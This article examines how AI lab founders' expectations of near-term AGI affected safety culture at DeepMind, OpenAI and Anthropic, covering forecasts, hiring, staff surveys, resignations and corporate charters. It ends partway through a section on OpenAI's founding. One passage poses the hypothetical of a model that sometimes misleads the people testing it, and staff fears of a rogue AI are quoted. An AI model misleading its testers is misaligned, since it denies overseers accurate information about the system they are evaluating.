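# How AI founders' belief in imminent general intelligence shaped safety at their companies

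## What is claimed and what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build it. They thought it might arrive within years or a few decades and might be dangerous, possibly to humanity as a whole.

People who study these companies disagree about how that belief affected them. All three have safety research teams, and their leaders have warned the public about the technology they sell. They also buy very large amounts of computing power ("compute") to build that technology faster. Some observers see real caution in this record. Others see a race or a sales pitch, and some think the belief explains little, because the companies hired people who would have worried about AI wherever they worked.

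### The companies

The best-known AGI-founded labs, meaning companies set up to build AGI or something beyond it, are these:

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London. Google bought it in 2014. Google DeepMind describes the present company as a merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.
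- 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic.
- 2023: Musk, who had left OpenAI's board five years earlier, started xAI.
- 2024: Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.

Founders or former staff of OpenAI started every later company on this list. The five labs therefore share people, and often arguments and grudges, so they are not independent tests of how a belief in AGI affects a company.

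### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's use, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. The term now has several official definitions. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

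A model that matched an ordinary adult on tests of reasoning, memory, learning and planning, but waited after every step for a person to tell it to go on, would meet DeepMind's definition. It would not meet OpenAI's, which requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people. It might also fall short on "work", since much paid work is physical, such as nursing, cooking and building. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention autonomy or paid work.

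People have also disagreed about whether real systems count as AGI. Musk has claimed in court filings against OpenAI that its GPT-4 model, released in 2023, was already a form of AGI, according to Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) in *Pathways to AGI*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compared models with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. The systems of that period were strong on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a graded scale by DeepMind researchers, on which chatbots of about 2024 rank as "Emerging" AGI. To rank as "Competent" AGI, a system has to match the median skilled adult at most tasks. Newer models have since beaten the GPT-5 score, but people still disagree about what to measure.

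Even DeepMind's researchers differ on which people to compare machines with. The graded scale compares them with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, across ten faculties, including attention and social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of these faculties to fail at some tasks that most people can do.

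*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under one family, which considers only task performance, and did not hold under three. Under the economic family, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. It does show how a company could announce AGI, or deny having it, by choosing a different definition and without changing its systems.

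The choice of definition can have financial consequences. Fletcher and Vu Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits, which is not a measure of cognition. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann prefers the term "transformative AI", which he would recognise when AI agents could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, without employers realising they were AI. The terms also change over time. The heise online article *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a new set of OpenAI principles as less about a future AGI and more about present problems than the 2018 Charter. Two founders who give different dates for AGI may therefore be forecasting different things.

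### Timelines, and three beliefs that people run together

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. A short timeline means years, and a long one means many decades. Forecasters usually give odds instead of a single date, and the odds depend heavily on the question. Aguilera Briones cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, they gave even odds by 2116. The survey predates three years of fast progress, so its dates are a poor guide to what experts think now, but the 69-year gap between two similar questions is still a reason to be careful when comparing forecasts.

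The same experts gave a 10% chance that the earlier of those events would happen by 2027. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone would consider a 10% chance enough to act on, so a founder can behave as if AGI were close while believing it probably isn't.

The beliefs that AGI is possible, that it is near, and that it is dangerous are separate. A person who holds only the first has little reason to start a company this year. One who also thinks AGI is near has a reason to hurry, whether for profit or for the good AGI might do. Someone who thinks AGI is dangerous but not near might take a university post and begin a long research programme. Only a person who holds all three beliefs has grounds for wanting safety work urgently, and even that person needs a further reason to conclude that they should build AGI themselves.

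Documents from the labs give the three different weight. In its Charter, OpenAI calls the timeline uncertain but still treats the danger as real. Dragan and colleagues say directly that AGI "could be here within the coming years". DeepMind published a 145-page safety paper alongside that statement. Axios covered the paper in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) and described a rift between people determined to beat China to AGI and researchers afraid of releasing it before anyone can control it. Both groups expect AGI fairly soon but fear different things, so we can't predict what a company will do from a short timeline alone.

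People can also worry about AI and have no patience with the idea of AGI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) study how organisations cause disasters and think AI companies are repeating old mistakes. They regard talk of hypothetical future systems as a distraction from the harm that current systems cause.

### Safety culture

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster, but did not define it until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). They defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its staff, that ensure safety issues get first priority and "the attention warranted by their significance". In plainer terms, a safety culture is the shared assumptions, habits and incentives that determine whether people raise warnings of danger, hear them and act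 on them.

The hardest term to apply in the definition is "significance". In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) quotes Constance Perin, who observed four nuclear plants and saw judging significance in a particular case as the whole difficulty. This is harder in an AI company because the judgement depends partly on a forecast. If a model sometimes misleads the people testing it, an engineer who expects AGI in 2090 may log a product defect, while a colleague who expects it in three years may see an early sign of catastrophe. A belief about timelines could therefore change a safety culture by changing how significant people judge a problem to be.

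Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous things with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which they called high-reliability organisations. They found that these organisations had built-in backups, trained constantly, left decisions to the people nearest the problem, and paid close attention to small anomalies. Silbey is sceptical of the theory that grew out of this work. It first ruled out learning by trial and error and later recommended it, and when an organisation with all the right features had an accident, theorists tended to blame poor management or adjust the criteria. She also points to Scott Sagan's archival study of American nuclear weapons, in which a backup created a hazard. In 1968 a bomber carrying four of the weapons crashed in Greenland while flying as a backup to the missiles.

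The IAEA's advisers expected every operator to insist that it already had a safety culture, so they listed things an outsider could check. Several of these also apply to AI companies.

One question is who can stop a release. The IAEA wanted independent internal units that report to senior management, and a written policy under which safety can override production. Kroll and colleagues list a safety review without a veto as a sign of bad incentives in AI firms. The best evidence that someone can stop a release is a launch that was delayed by a veto. An unused veto is hard to interpret, since it may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to use it.

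The treatment of dissenters also matters. The IAEA's advisers warned against punishments that teach staff to hide mistakes. Tolerating dissent is not enough, though. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but managers at NASA and its contractor went ahead. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissent needs protected channels, standing and a real capacity to affect decisions. They add that appointing an official devil's advocate does little when everyone knows the objections are a formality. At an AI lab, it matters whether people who object keep their jobs and access to information, and whether those who leave are free to talk.

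Resources are the easiest sign to count, but also the easiest to misread. The IAEA's standard was enough money and experienced staff to do safety work without undue haste. For an AI lab the equivalents are researchers, compute and weeks of testing before launch. But a company can count the wrong thing, as BP did before a 2005 accident at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had taken improving injury rates among individual workers as proof that its plants were safe. Silbey relates that an independent panel later found underfunded management and under-resourced safety programmes. A lab that points to its models' scores on safety tests may be making a similar mistake.

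A company cannot acquire a safety culture by adding these items one at a time. Silbey has complained that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed, and Kroll and colleagues take up the warning. They argue that culture makes certain acts legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one. Whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on whether the organisation has decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss. Silbey adds that the people who know most about a hazard often sit low in the hierarchy, where their superiors don't find them credible. So the existence of a safety team or a safety framework (a company's written policy tying specified dangerous capabilities to required safeguards) is weaker evidence of a safety culture than it seems. Silbey also argues that talk of safety culture can itself reassure people that a hazardous and profitable technology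 is under control.

### Four readings

According to the caution reading, the founders mean what they say, and the labs have safety teams and frameworks because people who expect a dangerous technology soon prepare for it earlier. Evidence for this reading would be that a lab's leaders came to expect AGI sooner and then gave something up for safety, for instance by holding back a finished model while rivals shipped theirs. Evidence against it would be that timelines shortened while safety work got a shrinking share of staff and compute.

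The same belief can also lead people to neglect safety. If they think AGI is near and that whoever builds it first will shape what follows, they may fear coming second and see testing as lost time. This is the race reading. OpenAI itself raised the worry in its Charter, which mentions a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Kroll and colleagues list talk of an "AI race" as a symptom of permanent rush, the condition in which organisations make up for delays by cutting into safety margins. Internal messages in which a manager shortened testing because a rival seemed close to AGI would support the race reading. Evidence that companies with no interest in AGI skimped on safety in the same ways would weaken it, since ordinary competition would then explain the haste.

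On the self-interest reading, talk of imminent AGI served mainly to bring in money, staff and authority. Fletcher and Vu Khan call the companies' definitions of AGI political instruments that legitimise their business models. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether the term is useful while the company continues to raise capital on the promise of AGI. Sincere believers also need money, so fundraising alone doesn't show whether founders believed their forecasts. It would be much stronger evidence for the self-interest reading if founders gave short timelines to investors and vague ones to regulators. The reading would be much weaker if founders had made the same forecasts privately, years before they had anything to sell.

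Finally, the belief may have had little effect by itself. On the selection reading, the labs attracted people who already cared about AI risk and would have built safety teams at any employer that let them. The founders' belief might still have helped attract them, which makes this reading hard to separate fully from the caution reading. It would gain support if a lab's safety practices changed when particular people left, even though its leaders' timelines stayed the same. Staff who arrived with no interest in AI risk and took up safety work only as they came to expect AGI soon would be evidence against it.

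## Interviews and fieldwork on what founders and staff believed

In 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg was a postdoctoral researcher who expected human-level AI between about 2025 and 2028. A blog post from that December, Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), records his forecast and his 90% confidence that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. Legg held this belief before he had a company to promote, which suggests that it didn't begin as a way to raise money. His forecast doesn't rule out that motive for other founders who predicted imminent AGI.

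### Legg's forecast from 2001 to 2025

Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, traces his expectations about AGI to about 2001. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he credited *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. This growth would make algorithms that could exploit them more valuable, so he expected researchers to look for such algorithms and find some. Better algorithms would then make compute and data more valuable and attract more investment. He expected that in the 2020s people would be able to train a model on more data than a human takes in over a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually make AGI possible.

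That is a good description of what happened, but Legg gave it after much of it had happened, and people tend to remember their predictions as better than they were. The 2009 post confirms the date and shows that he was already reasoning from computing speed, since he expected machines capable of 10^18 operations a second to be commonplace by 2020. The argument about data comes from his later recollection.

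On the last day of 2011, Legg announced that he was leaving his prediction for the arrival of AGI unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war got in the way. A log-normal distribution rises steeply to a peak and then falls slowly, which suits this forecast because AGI could arrive very late but could not arrive before the forecast was made. The mode is the most likely year, at the peak. The mean is the average of all the possible years, weighted by their probability, and it is later than the mode because of the long tail of late dates.

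Those two numbers determine the rest of the curve. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time, the mode is e^(μ−σ²) and the mean is e^(μ+σ²/2). Counting from 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean is 17, so σ is about 0.36 and the median, e^μ, is about 16 years. Legg was therefore giving AGI even odds of arriving by about 2027 and a 10% chance of taking until after 2036. In an interview the same year, he put the 10%, 50% and 90% points at 2018, 2028 and 2050. The medians of the two forecasts differ by about a year, but their 90% points differ by 14 years, so the curve was probably more a sketch of his opinion than the output of a model.

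A date 17 years away was also quite ordinary. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that 15 to 25 years ahead was the most common answer among experts and non-experts alike. It could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from old predictions that had already failed. Someone who always predicted AI about 17 years ahead would have said 2039 in 2022, but Legg kept roughly the same date. On the company's own podcast, *DeepMind*, he said in 2022 that he had always put the chance at about 50-50 by "2030-ish". In 2023 he told Patel that it was 50% by 2028.

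In 2011 he also predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI" would arrive within eight years. It would be a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt. DeepMind's closest match was Gato, one model that handled images, video games and physical actions. It came out in 2022, more than two years late.

In the 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction soon after reaching human level, he said it might be 5% or might be 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He wanted much more money spent on the problem but thought the main obstacle was cultural, because the serious study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people expected AGI within their lifetimes. He also said that an arms race might result if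 large companies or governments come to expect AGI and "start to secretly panic". Legg had therefore put forward both the caution reading and the race reading a year after co-founding DeepMind.

The interviewer also asked whether people should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, and he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky until they had something concrete to study. This comes close to explaining why someone who thought AGI dangerous would still decide to build it. But it is a better argument for studying possible designs than for racing to complete one, and Legg did not say where he would draw the line between the two.

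By 2025 Shane Legg had kept the same date for AGI but defined the term more exactly. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. A system would count as minimal AGI if it passed a broad set of tests of ordinary human abilities and teams of people with full access to its workings found no gap after months of searching.

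It is hard to tell whether Legg kept his date by lowering his standard for AGI, because in 2011 he gave no precise definition and called "human level" a rather vague term. But he was already using the lower standard in 2023, at least two years before he named it, when he described AGI to Patel as a machine that does the cognitive things people "typically do".

DeepMind's conduct changed a great deal between 2010 and 2025, but co-founder Legg's timeline for general intelligence barely moved, so a shift in his timeline can't explain the change.

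### How the other founders' dates moved

Demis Hassabis's forecasts did change. On the podcast in 2022 he said he wouldn't be very surprised if AGI came in "the next decade or two", meaning the 2030s or early 2040s. He also said it might be best to pause work on performance as AGI approached, while the world's best mathematicians analysed the systems and perhaps proved things about their limits.

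Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei compared their forecasts for AGI at Davos in January 2026, and the World Economic Forum published the transcript. Hassabis stood by his forecast from a year earlier, a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and thought one or two ingredients might still be missing. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported his later forecasts in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he considered AGI very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and by October he said two to three.

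Hassabis gave the October figure in an interview with Ben Cohen of *The Wall Street Journal*, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). In four months, his estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved from 2029–2031 to roughly 2028–2029. He also sets a high standard for AGI. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis proposed an "Einstein Test" for it.

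Amodei had predicted in early 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a human can do, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields. In Davos he said he didn't expect to be far off. He reasoned that models good at coding and AI research would help build the next models, which would be better at both. Some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code themselves. He said AI could not easily speed up chip manufacturing or shorten training time, but he found it very hard to see the whole process taking longer than a few years.

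Sam Altman's expectations are harder to determine. In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, which points to roughly the first half of the 2030s. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he responded to rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI by telling followers that it had not and would not deploy AGI the next month. That summer he called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to the newsletter Enlightened Spectator, which also notes that OpenAI's commercial terms with Microsoft would have changed if its board had declared AGI. He therefore had business reasons to be careful with the word, whatever he expected privately.

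In April 2024, weeks after making his court claim about GPT-4, Elon Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive within two years. Ilya Sutskever gave no date in his best-known remark, which he made to his team at OpenAI in 2023: "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Intelligibberish (2026) repeats the remark from the journalist Karen Hao's reporting and adds his reason, that governments everywhere would want the technology and its makers would need physical protection. In 2025, when he was running his own company, Sutskever told an interviewer that a machine able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

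| Founder | Date | Forecast | What was to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | December 2011 | likeliest year 2025, mean 2028 | human-level AGI, not defined further |
| Legg | 2025 | 50% by 2028 | "minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks most people typically do |
| Hassabis | March 2022 | within a decade or two | AGI, not defined further |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade | all human cognitive capabilities |
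| Hassabis | October 2026 | two to three years | all the cognitive abilities of the human mind |
| Musk | April 2024 | probably within two years | AI smarter than the smartest human |
| Altman | September 2024 | possibly a few thousand days | superintelligence |
| Amodei | early 2025, upheld January 2026 | 2026 or 2027 | everything a human can do, at Nobel level in many fields |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | five to twenty years | a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people |

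The last column matters as much as the third. Amodei's date is only a year or two earlier than Legg's, but Amodei is forecasting a machine at the level of a Nobel laureate, which is much closer to what Legg calls full AGI. Legg's even-odds forecast for full AGI is between about 2031 and 2034, so the two disagree by at least four years and perhaps eight. Hassabis, for years the more cautious of DeepMind's two forecasters, now expects the more demanding version of AGI sooner than Legg does.

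The founders also hear one another's forecasts. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and had talked with him on and off about AGI safety ever since. Agreement among five founders on short timelines is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers would be. Every forecast in the table was made after its author had co-founded a company. Legg's 2009 post shows that his belief came first, but the other founders' statements here don't show the same for them. OpenAI's founders did discuss dates in private emails while arguing about money for computing power, and those emails are better evidence of sincerity than public statements.

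### Hiring people who would not laugh

Around 2010, most AI researchers thought AGI was a ridiculous subject. Legg recalled on the DeepMind podcast that people in the field rolled their eyes and walked away when he brought it up, and said that some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

Legg told Time in 2023 that in job interviews he would often talk to applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". He wanted to test how comfortable they were thinking beyond the state of the art. A lot of people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with Legg had led her to worry about her children's future.

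An applicant could pass this test without believing in the 2028 date. But the test would tend to keep out people who thought the premise was nonsense, who would have been the most likely to challenge it as employees. Such hiring can help a safety culture, because colleagues who take AGI seriously will see an odd test result as worth reporting. It can also leave a company with few people who will question the argument that somebody responsible has to build AGI first.

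People who were willing to think about AGI were not necessarily willing to work on its dangers. Legg told Patel that safety researchers were very hard to hire in the early years. DeepMind found its first in about 2013. He had already published on AGI safety, but he agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that giving up the rest of his research would hurt his career. This counts against a simple version of the selection reading, since a founder who was worried about AGI looked for safety researchers and still had trouble finding them.

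The belief had also become less common at DeepMind by the time the company was large. Legg started an internal AGI community with a messaging channel, talks and outside speakers, and by 2023 it had about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the staff. Many of the other 1,800 or so may have expected AGI without joining. Still, many of DeepMind's researchers were working on fusion reactors, weather forecasting or deforestation, and Legg did not think that AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was likely to be on the path to AGI.

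Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020), a summary of an investigation by Hao, reports that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to its Charter. An employee paid on that basis who professes faith in the mission may well be sincere, but an outsider has little way of telling.

The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023), Kevin Roose found that many of the company's early hires were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and that took up the danger of AI early. This fits the view that people already concerned about safety chose to work there. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, told Roose that many others arrived thinking AI was important but doubting the long-term fears, and became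 concerned when they saw how fast the systems were improving. If he is right, the expectation of AGI was turning people towards safety, though this is an executive's account of his own staff. A proper test would be to ask new employees the same questions when they join and again a year later.

### Inside the labs and around them

In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study the AI safety culture that many of these recruits came from. They treat it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student reads *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI, takes advice from a forum, gets a job building language models, and spends evenings reading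 safety papers posted to the same forum. In a later talk hosted by UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed asked how AGI went from a niche thought experiment to something that policymakers and journalists treat as inevitable.

The study makes it plausible that people picked up short timelines from their friends instead of working them out themselves. The timelines could still be right, since people also learn true things from their friends. Because the study covers a whole community, it can't show how many people at DeepMind or OpenAI held the belief, or how strongly.

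Between March 2023 and February 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers to imagine a world that had avoided a catastrophe and say what had prevented it. They were told to answer from their own view of the world without deferring to others. The interviewer changed the questions along the way and acknowledged that the sample was biased, so the interviews are more useful for the researchers' arguments than for estimating how many held each view.

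Hao reported on OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review* in 2019 and 2020 and spent three days in its office. By her account, reproduced in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she did nearly three dozen interviews, some with OpenAI's staff and former staff and others with people outside the company. Many of them insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to talk or feared retaliation. She concluded that competitiveness and the need for money had eroded the company's founding ideals of openness and collaboration.

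The closest thing to a poll of timelines inside a lab founded to build AGI is OpenAI's yearly employee vote on when AGI would arrive. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that answers differed widely and that half the lab bet AGI would probably come within 15 years, or by about 2035. Most of the staff treated the vote as a fun way to bond, so the figure deserves only modest weight. Employees may also have meant different things by AGI. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao remembers people joking that every employee would define it differently.

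For her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, Hao interviewed about 250 people, some 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees and executives. That is roughly seven times the number of interviews behind her 2020 article, though the group still includes only people who were willing to talk to her. In an interview with Big Think about the book, she says the founders' fear of AGI may have been genuine, but that the altruistic mission also worked as marketing and helped to justify the company's growth. This version of the self-interest reading is harder to refute because it does not assume that anyone lied, so evidence that the founders were sincere does not contradict it.

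Reporters visited Anthropic by invitation. Roose spent several weeks there in 2023, when it had 160 employees, interviewing executives and engineers and sitting in on product meetings before a launch. He had expected optimistic talk about tutoring and medicine, but found that the staff "were more interested in scaring me". One had trouble falling asleep because he was worried about AI. Another estimated a 20% chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade. Kaplan said that some people at the company thought AGI, meaning a system as capable as a college-educated person, was five to ten years away. The calmest person Roose met was Ben Mann, a founder, who was "not too concerned".

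Anthropic had invited Roose after he wrote about a frightening conversation with another company's chatbot, so it was giving access to a journalist who already took the subject seriously. He reports the suspicion that labs stoke fear as backdoor marketing, and observes that the company's obsession with safety had improved its image and its standing with lawmakers. But a dozen anxious engineers are difficult to coach, and a company faking its fear probably would not have included Mann.

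Gideon Lewis-Kraus of *The New Yorker* later spent months reporting on Anthropic. In Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), he describes the "gracious and gentle and firm" press officers who accompanied him and a building where visitors could enter only two floors. He generalised that almost everyone at Anthropic thought the company and the whole industry were moving too fast. Some told him openly that they should slow down or even stop, and that they would welcome an outside force that made everybody do so. Others said that if Anthropic held back, it would leave AI development to rivals who cared more about power.

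The company was by then worth about $350 billion, and its staff sounded much as they had to Roose when it had raised little more than $1 billion. It had grown despite their fear, which had not visibly lessened. The same people held the belief described in the caution reading and gave the justification predicted in the race reading, and they saw this as a collective problem that no company could solve alone.

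The writer Jasmine Sun, who calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", doesn't go through press offices, so no company chose whom she met. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, describes her going to the San Francisco parties where people from every faction of the AI world mix. Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, says she also draws on conferences and off-the-record conversations. Sun found that many AI researchers expect mass job losses, and that some think their technology might kill everyone and are building it anyway. She also met a man who thought superintelligent AIs more deserving of the future than humans, a view she doesn't consider common in the labs. Readers can't check what she heard, and people who go to parties to argue about AI may care about it more than colleagues who don't.

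### Surveys, and the people who speak up

Surveys of lab staff are scarce. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 safety practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Fifty-one experts responded. Lab staff gave the highest average rating, 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society respondents and 1.16 for academics, and both gaps were statistically significant. Nearly all respondents wanted labs to assess risks before release and bring in outside auditors.

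Disagreement was greatest, at 16%, over avoiding sudden jumps in capability, one of the few items that would directly limit how fast a lab advances, though most respondents still supported it. The survey suggests that lab insiders who worked on safety wanted more of it than outsiders did, which fits both the caution and selection readings. But Schuett and colleagues chose respondents for their expertise in safety and governance, so the survey captures few ordinary engineers' opinions, and they did not ask when respondents expected AGI. The survey also measured support for what labs should do, which doesn't show that labs do it.

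Most other evidence about staff comes from people who chose to speak, often after leaving. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded that general AI was closer than the decades he had once assumed, and resigned from Google in 2023 to talk freely about risk (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. The Decoder reports that he also complained of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI risk. If he is right, the silence of those who stayed is poor evidence that they were content.

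Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. Coxon had just quit and had reason to be harsh, but two colleagues who were staying publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

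Marks's remark deserves a proper study. If it is true, fear of AI does not fade as people gain stock and status, which would count against the view that the fear is only for show. But senior staff also chose the company's strategy, and they may have been promoted partly because they shared its founders' outlook.

All three men worked in research, and two of them run safety teams. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), published seven months before Coxon resigned, reported that most people at these companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without damage to society or big job losses. Axios gave no figures for this, but people who are content with their employer rarely post long threads about it, so public statements may underrepresent them.

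The broadest sign of staff opinion is a July 2026 letter in which employees of several frontier companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. Fortune reported more than 1,100 signatories, including co-founders of Anthropic, and Nolan, in the same magazine, reported more than 1,300. People who sign such a letter keep their jobs and give their names, so it includes far more people than the handful who resign or talk to reporters anonymously. It shows that many of those building the technology wanted some means of slowing it down, but nobody can tell what share of the workforce they represent without knowing how many colleagues read the letter and declined to sign.

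## Charters and company structures

Unlike most of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter, founders have formal power to slow their companies down, at least for a while. When they set up a company or sell it, they can write promises about AGI into contracts, charters and share classes. These documents show what founders wanted to be held to at the time, which may differ from how they later behaved. They are better evidence of belief when a promise would be expensive to keep and someone else could enforce it.

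### DeepMind's sale to Google

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an account of who controls DeepMind, opens with Demis Hassabis speaking at a conference beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010. He was explaining what he wanted to build, and hesitated just before he said "AGI".

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Google could supply compute and a steady income, and in return the founders wanted limits on its control. 9to5Google, summarising Hodson's article, reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, which gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created". Hodson learnt of the contract from an unnamed person familiar with the deal, and DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board.

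The agreement sets no date, but it is evidence of what the sellers expected. Founders who thought AGI was a century away would have had little reason to use their bargaining power on who would control it. Google's signature is much weaker evidence, because an executive who thought AGI was a fantasy could sign away control of it without expecting to lose anything, and get an excellent research team in exchange.

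Press accounts of the sale also describe a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Armies can use systems far weaker than AGI, so that promise could come under pressure long before AGI exists. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes a campaign to stop Google from signing a military AI deal, at a time when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept deals with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The writer wanted Google DeepMind to keep an existing commitment against supporting "killer robots", and spent months asking senior people known for their concern about AI ethics to act. Nearly all declined. This is one side of a dispute, but it suggests that a promise may have little effect when the people with the standing to defend it stay quiet.

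DeepMind's managers kept asking for more independence after the sale, so they presumably did not think its terms were enough. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), they proposed several options, including a partial spinout and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. That left DeepMind with an ethics board, made up mostly of Google executives, to review its work.

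Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to speed up its response to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman. By October, when he forecast that AGI was two to three years away, he no longer ran the company day to day, and he had less control over AGI than when it seemed distant and he was bargaining over who would control it.

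### OpenAI's 2015 announcement

OpenAI's founders avoided the problem of having an owner by starting a nonprofit. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Researchers had once expected solving chess to lead to general intelligence, and it had not. But the founders wanted a leading research institution to exist when human-level AI came within reach, one that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

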